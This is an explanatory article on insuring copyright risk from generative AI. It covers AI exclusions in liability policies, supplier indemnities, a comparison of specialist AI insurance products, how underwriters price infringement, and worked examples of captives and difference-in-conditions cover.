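A client that wants protection from an advertising agency's copyright mistakes shouldn't rely on the agency's CGL policy, even one with no AI exclusion. The client should require the agency to carry media liability or errors-and-omissions cover that includes copyright and doesn't exclude AI-made content.

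The same problem can arise with the agency's freelancers, whose own policies may exclude AI. Gallagher suggests that contractors consider addressing AI exclusions in their subcontracts. The agency could also require freelancers to disclose which AI tools they used, since it can't meet a supplier's conditions for a tool it doesn't know about.

### What a deployer should check

Insurers often introduce AI exclusions through form changes at renewal, warns LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*. A company should therefore ask its broker for every endorsement, not just a summary of the policy. CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 are easy to find by number on a CGL policy, but insurers' own exclusions on media and errors-and-omissions policies may have less obvious names. (LaPorte, who is the marketing chief of the security company Morphisec, also writes that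 ISO's wording has reached a large majority of new commercial forms. He attributes this to unnamed industry estimates, and no public count supports it.)

The exclusion's definition of AI matters as much as its title. A shop may use AI without realizing it, for example if its photo-editing software fills in backgrounds with a generative model. The shop should ask whether the exclusion covers AI built into ordinary software and AI that a supplier used. It can then try to negotiate an exception for the uses it can't avoid.

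To be covered by an indemnity, the company needs to check that the supplier's list includes its exact subscription and feature, and that the required filters are on. It should also keep a copy of the terms, because they change often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) shows that the company clarified its terms on AI output as recently as November 15, 2026.

As Forcucci recommends, someone should check a picture for watermarks, trademarks and close similarities to existing works before the company publishes it. A search for matching images takes a few minutes and could prevent a claim. If the search finds a close match, the company has to act on it, because publishing the picture anyway could forfeit both the indemnity and the insurance.

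The most useful record is the raw output, saved before anyone edits it, along with the prompt, the date, the tool's name and a list of later changes. It can show that the infringing part came from the generator and not the designer, which the company would need to prove if an AI supplier refused to pay because of an edit. It can also show that an employee drew a disputed picture without AI, which means an AI exclusion doesn't apply.

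These records can also hurt the company. If its policy excludes AI and it has no indemnity, proof that a picture came from an image generator mainly helps the insurer. The company still can't safely delete the records once it expects a lawsuit, because US courts can penalize a party that destroys relevant evidence.

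## What AI copyright cover can still be bought?

A company that uses AI can still buy insurance against a claim that its AI output copies someone's work. A developer will find it much harder to insure against claims over how it trained its model, because none of the specialist AI products on sale in December 2026 appears to expressly cover them. Several don't mention copyright. They cover AI that gives wrong answers or breaks down, but a picture can infringe a copyright even when the model worked as intended.

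The table compares six products, using statements by the companies involved where possible. These statements come from Atrium (one of Testudo's insurers), Armilla (2026), HSB, CFC (2026) and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Big "I" lists the claims Testudo covers. HSB's limit comes from Jones's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, and Mosaic's terms from Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

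| Product | Insurers behind it | Who can buy it | Limit | Copyright claims over output | Training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | Companies that use other firms' AI | $9.25 million | Covered | Developers can't buy it |
| Armilla | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex | AI companies and businesses that use AI | $25 million | Not named | Not named |
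| Munich Re's aiSure IP Liability | Munich Re | AI providers and users | Set case by case | Covered | Not promised |
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold through Mosaic | Mosaic, with Munich Re's expertise | AI developers and vendors | 15 million US dollars, Canadian dollars or euros | Not named | Not named |
| HSB AI Liability | HSB's partner insurers | Small and midsized US businesses | $100,000 without HSB's approval | Covered | Not named |
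| CFC's media policy | Not announced | Media and creative businesses | Not announced | Covered | Not named |

Most of these details come from sales material. Whether a claim is covered depends on the policy wording, so a buyer needs to read it before relying on any of these details.

### Cover for companies that use AI

Testudo is a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning insurers in the Lloyd's market let it sell policies on their behalf. Its claims-made policy covers copyright, trademark and defamation claims over AI output. Before the launch, Testudo told Big "I" that it wouldn't yet insure developers because tech errors-and-omissions policies already covered them. That is optimistic for training claims, since those policies may exclude copyright or cover it only up to a small sublimit. Testudo also turned away companies that modify a model to create their own AI system, so an advertising agency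 that retrained an image generator on its clients' old campaigns might not qualify.

HSB, a Munich Re company, designed its product for businesses whose general liability policies contain the ISO exclusions. In its launch statement, HSB gave the unauthorized use of content in a marketing brochure as an example of a covered claim. Businesses can buy the cover only as an addition to a policy from one of HSB's partner insurers. A partner insurer could therefore add ISO's exclusion to a business's policy and then sell that business HSB's cover for some of the excluded claims.

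The $100,000 limit is small even for a shop. If a claim over one advertisement cost $210,000 in legal fees and settlement, the shop would pay $110,000 itself, assuming both counted toward the limit. Partner insurers can approve limits up to $100,000 themselves, so a larger limit may be available with HSB's agreement.

CFC has taken the simpler approach of adding AI wording to policies it already sold. In June 2026, it announced changes to seven, including its tech errors-and-omissions, media and intellectual property policies. Since July 30, its media policy has expressly covered intellectual property infringement where AI contributed to the content. This may be the most useful development for advertising agencies, because the standard CGL form excludes most of their copyright claims anyway.

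CFC changed its intellectual property policy on September 23, six days after the Microsoft and OpenAI documents became public (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). The change was the latest step in a rollout CFC had already announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*), but it shows that at least one insurer went ahead with cover for AI and intellectual property after the headlines about theft.

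Intellectual property policies may also be a developer's best chance of cover for a claim over AI training. National Law Review's *Insuring Intellectual Property* (2025) recommended them to companies worried about suits over training data. Even if a policy expressly mentions AI, the insurer can refuse a particular developer or exclude lawsuits the developer already faces.

### Cover for AI that doesn't work properly

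Munich Re has insured AI since 2018, mostly by guaranteeing performance. A software company might promise that its model will catch 99 percent of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. The policy sold through Mosaic similarly covers "defined AI performance failures". Such policies might not cover copyright infringement, because an image generator could meet every performance target and still copy an illustration.

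In December 2023, Munich Re was still working with clients to extend its AI insurance to copyright infringement, according to S&P Global (2023). It now sells aiSure IP Liability, which covers legal costs and lawsuits over output that is "substantially similar" to someone's work. Munich Re separately warns AI providers that copyright owners can sue them over training, but its description of the policy mentions only output.

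Armilla has the highest published limit, $25 million in total per company. The claims it lists over AI output include defamation, trade secrets and breaches of confidentiality, but not copyright. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* likewise describes the cover in terms of algorithmic errors, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) and "hallucinations". Armilla calls its policy "all-risks", which normally means it covers anything it doesn't exclude, and says it now includes traditional general liability cover. Copyright claims over advertisements could therefore be covered, but a buyer should get that confirmed in writing.

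Some of the newest products focus on AI agents. Cowbell's policy for small US businesses, launched in November 2026, applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, leaks data, discriminates or produces "inaccurate or unsafe outputs", according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). The listed triggers don't include copyright, and an infringing picture isn't inaccurate or obviously unsafe. In October, Hinton reported that the startup Harbor had raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk.

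### How underwriters try to price infringement

An underwriter has to estimate how often claims will arise and how much each will cost. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes a way to estimate part of the frequency. The insurer and the customer agree on a numerical measure of similarity and a threshold above which an output counts as a violation. They then give the model a representative sample of prompts and count the outputs that cross the threshold.

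Suppose 2 out of 10,000 test pictures are too similar to existing works, and the customer publishes 50,000 AI pictures a year. The insurer would expect 10 of those pictures to cross the threshold. If one in 50 of those leads to a claim costing $210,000, the expected loss is $42,000 a year. But two hits are too few for a precise estimate. Chance alone could produce that result if the true rate were anywhere from about an eighth of the measured one to more than three times as high, which puts the expected loss between roughly $5,000 and $150,000. The test also provides no information about how many owners will notice the copying and sue. (The numbers are invented.)

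A judge may measure similarity differently. Munich Re acknowledges that researchers' measures are detached from the legal test, and that the insurer and customer need a narrower definition of infringement than the law's. Under such a policy, a shop could lose a lawsuit over a picture that fell below the agreed similarity threshold and get nothing from its insurer.

Developers can also train a model in ways that make it less likely to produce copies. One technique compares the model's chance of producing a particular picture with what the chance would be if the picture had been left out of the training data. If the chances are 1 in 1,000 with the picture and 1 in a million without it, training on the picture made a copy 1,000 times more likely. Munich Re is willing to base cover on the probabilities such techniques provide. The techniques don't help with a claim about the training itself if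 the developer still copied the picture.

Testudo relies on much less information. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross that it could produce a quote within an hour, based on who provides the customer's model, how the customer uses AI and general facts about its business. Testudo combines these with data on US lawsuits. Armilla's policies include an independent assessment of the customer's AI system, and the company says it draws on more than 500 evaluations. An assessment should reveal more than a short questionnaire, but if it tests for hallucinations, it won't necessarily detect copying.

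The lawsuit data is thin. In June 2025, Testudo put the median AI lawsuit settlement at about $4 million, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025). Many settlements are confidential, so the public ones may not be typical, and a median doesn't measure how large the biggest settlements are. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement later that year was 375 times Testudo's median. Testudo's growth figures were also unstable. New suits were up 23 percent in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, but adding April raised the increase to 81 percent.

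There is even less data on ordinary business customers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies using AI "barely register" in a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Claims against these companies may be rare, or copyright owners may not have started looking for infringement by them yet. An insurer that sets its prices on the assumption that claims are rare could lose money if owners just haven't started looking.

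To cover claims about training, an underwriter would want records of where the data came from, which licenses allowed the copying and how many of the works were registered. Even with complete records, the underwriter can't predict how a court will rule on fair use. Output filters reduce copying by the finished model but don't affect copies made during training.

No insurer appears to have published evidence that any of these checks predicts copyright losses. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* comes closest, listing research that found changing the prompts given to image models could reduce the risk of infringing output. That research supports using such controls, but it doesn't show how many fewer claims a company would face. This uncertainty makes sublimits attractive to insurers. A $200,000 sublimit caps what the insurer pays if it underestimates the risk, and leaves the customer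 to cover any loss above that amount.

### How a captive pays an excluded claim

A captive can insure what other insurers have excluded, because its owner decides what it covers. Suppose an advertising company's media policy excludes AI. The company sets up a captive with $1 million and pays it an annual premium of $500,000 for a policy that covers AI copyright claims up to $2 million.

After three years the captive has $2.5 million, ignoring running costs and investment returns. An illustrator then wins $2 million from the company over an AI-made campaign. The media insurer refuses to pay because of the exclusion, so the company claims on its captive's policy. The captive pays the $2 million and has $500,000 left.

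The company has lost as much as if it had paid the illustrator itself, because all of the captive's money came from the company. The captive spread that cost over several years. If the award had come in the first year, after one premium, the captive would have had only $1.5 million, and the company would have had to find the other $500,000.

A captive can pass part of the loss to an outsider by buying reinsurance. Suppose it pays a reinsurer $150,000 a year to cover everything above the first $500,000 of a claim. The table shows the result of the same $2 million award after three years.

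| | No reinsurance | With reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| Captive's funds before the award | $2.5 million | $2.05 million |
| Paid by the captive | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Paid by the reinsurer | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Captive's funds afterward | $500,000 | $1.55 million |
| Total cost to the company, including reinsurance | $2 million | $950,000 |

Reinsurance would have cost $450,000 over the three years even if nobody had sued. It also works only if a reinsurer will accept AI copyright risk, and reinsurers have as much trouble pricing that risk as everyone else.

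For a large developer, a captive without reinsurance is mainly a savings plan. A developer that paid in $100 million a year would need 15 years to cover a settlement the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion one. It could pay in the full amount at the start only if it had that much to spare.

### Difference-in-conditions cover

Difference-in-conditions cover is a broader policy that sits above a company's existing policies and fills gaps in them. Unlike a captive, it moves the loss to another insurer. The company first reports a claim under its ordinary policy. If that insurer refuses because of an AI exclusion, the upper policy "drops down" and pays as if it were the first policy, after any retention. If the ordinary policy pays but its limit is too low, the upper policy can cover the excess.

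Suppose a furniture shop faces a $210,000 copyright claim over an AI-made advertisement, and its CGL insurer refuses to pay because of the AI exclusion CG 40 48. A difference-in-conditions policy with a $25,000 retention would pay $185,000 if it covered copyright. It would pay nothing if it had the same exclusion or covered only model errors.

Mayflower Specialty launched a program with this kind of layer in June 2026. The insurer Hadron issues the policies and reinsurers take part of the risk, according to *Mayflower and Hadron launch US dedicated affirmative AI liability program* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). The layer drops down to provide cover where older policies exclude AI, cap it at a lower limit or don't mention it. But the program covers errors-and-omissions, employment practices and directors-and-officers claims, so it probably wouldn't replace the shop's general liability cover. The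 announcement mentions model bias, drift and hallucination, but not copyright.

A company with two insurers can also face a dispute between them. If an employee copied the text of a brochure and a chatbot only corrected the spelling, the upper insurer could argue that the CGL exclusion doesn't apply and that the CGL insurer should pay. Armilla and Chaucer try to avoid such disputes with Vanguard AI, a package launched in February 2026. It combines Chaucer's cyber and tech policies with Armilla's AI policy and, according to Armilla, sets rules in advance for dividing a loss among them.

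### How the limits compare with developers' losses

The largest limits published by Armilla, Mosaic and Testudo add up to $49.25 million. That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, or enough to pay the $750 statutory minimum for some 65,700 works. A developer couldn't collect that sum for a training claim, because Testudo doesn't sell to developers and neither Armilla nor Mosaic names copyright as a covered risk. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million suggests that a broker can assemble more by combining policies from many insurers, though perhaps not for copyright.

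The limits are much better suited to companies that use AI. Testudo's $9.25 million limit would cover 44 claims of $210,000 each. A furniture shop mainly needs to know whether the policy covers copyright and what it costs.

### Is cyber insurance a good guide?

Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, expects AI insurance to follow cyber insurance from a niche product to a standard one. As with silent cyber, insurers found an unpriced risk in old policies, and specialists began selling cover for it as other insurers excluded it. The specialists may be overestimating how quickly the market will change. In 2025, Lewin-Smith predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, but only a few appeared to have started by April 2026.

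A white paper by Privcore uses cyber insurance to illustrate the underwriting cycle, in which insurers compete on price until losses mount, then charge more and cover less. Cyber insurers did this after ransomware losses surged around 2020. AI output cover will probably become expensive or scarce in a similar way if claims against ordinary businesses become common.

The comparison with cyber insurance works fairly well for output claims. Many businesses face separate, modest losses, which they can reduce by checking pictures before publishing them. Insurers should be able to learn from each year's claims, much as they learned which security measures stopped hackers. Munich Re says aiSure suits frequent, small losses.

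Claims over AI training are rare but very large, and many concern past copying. Developers can't undo the copying behind their current models. That may make asbestos a closer comparison than cyber risk, which companies can reduce by improving their security before the next attack. Insurers excluded asbestos in the 1980s, after manufacturers had exposed millions of people to it, and the two sides spent decades in court over what the older policies covered.

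A developer that trains a new model only on licensed work would be much easier to insure, because the underwriter could check the licenses and the result of a lawsuit wouldn't depend on fair use. If insurers start to offer substantial cover for training claims, they will probably offer it first to developers like that, who need it least.
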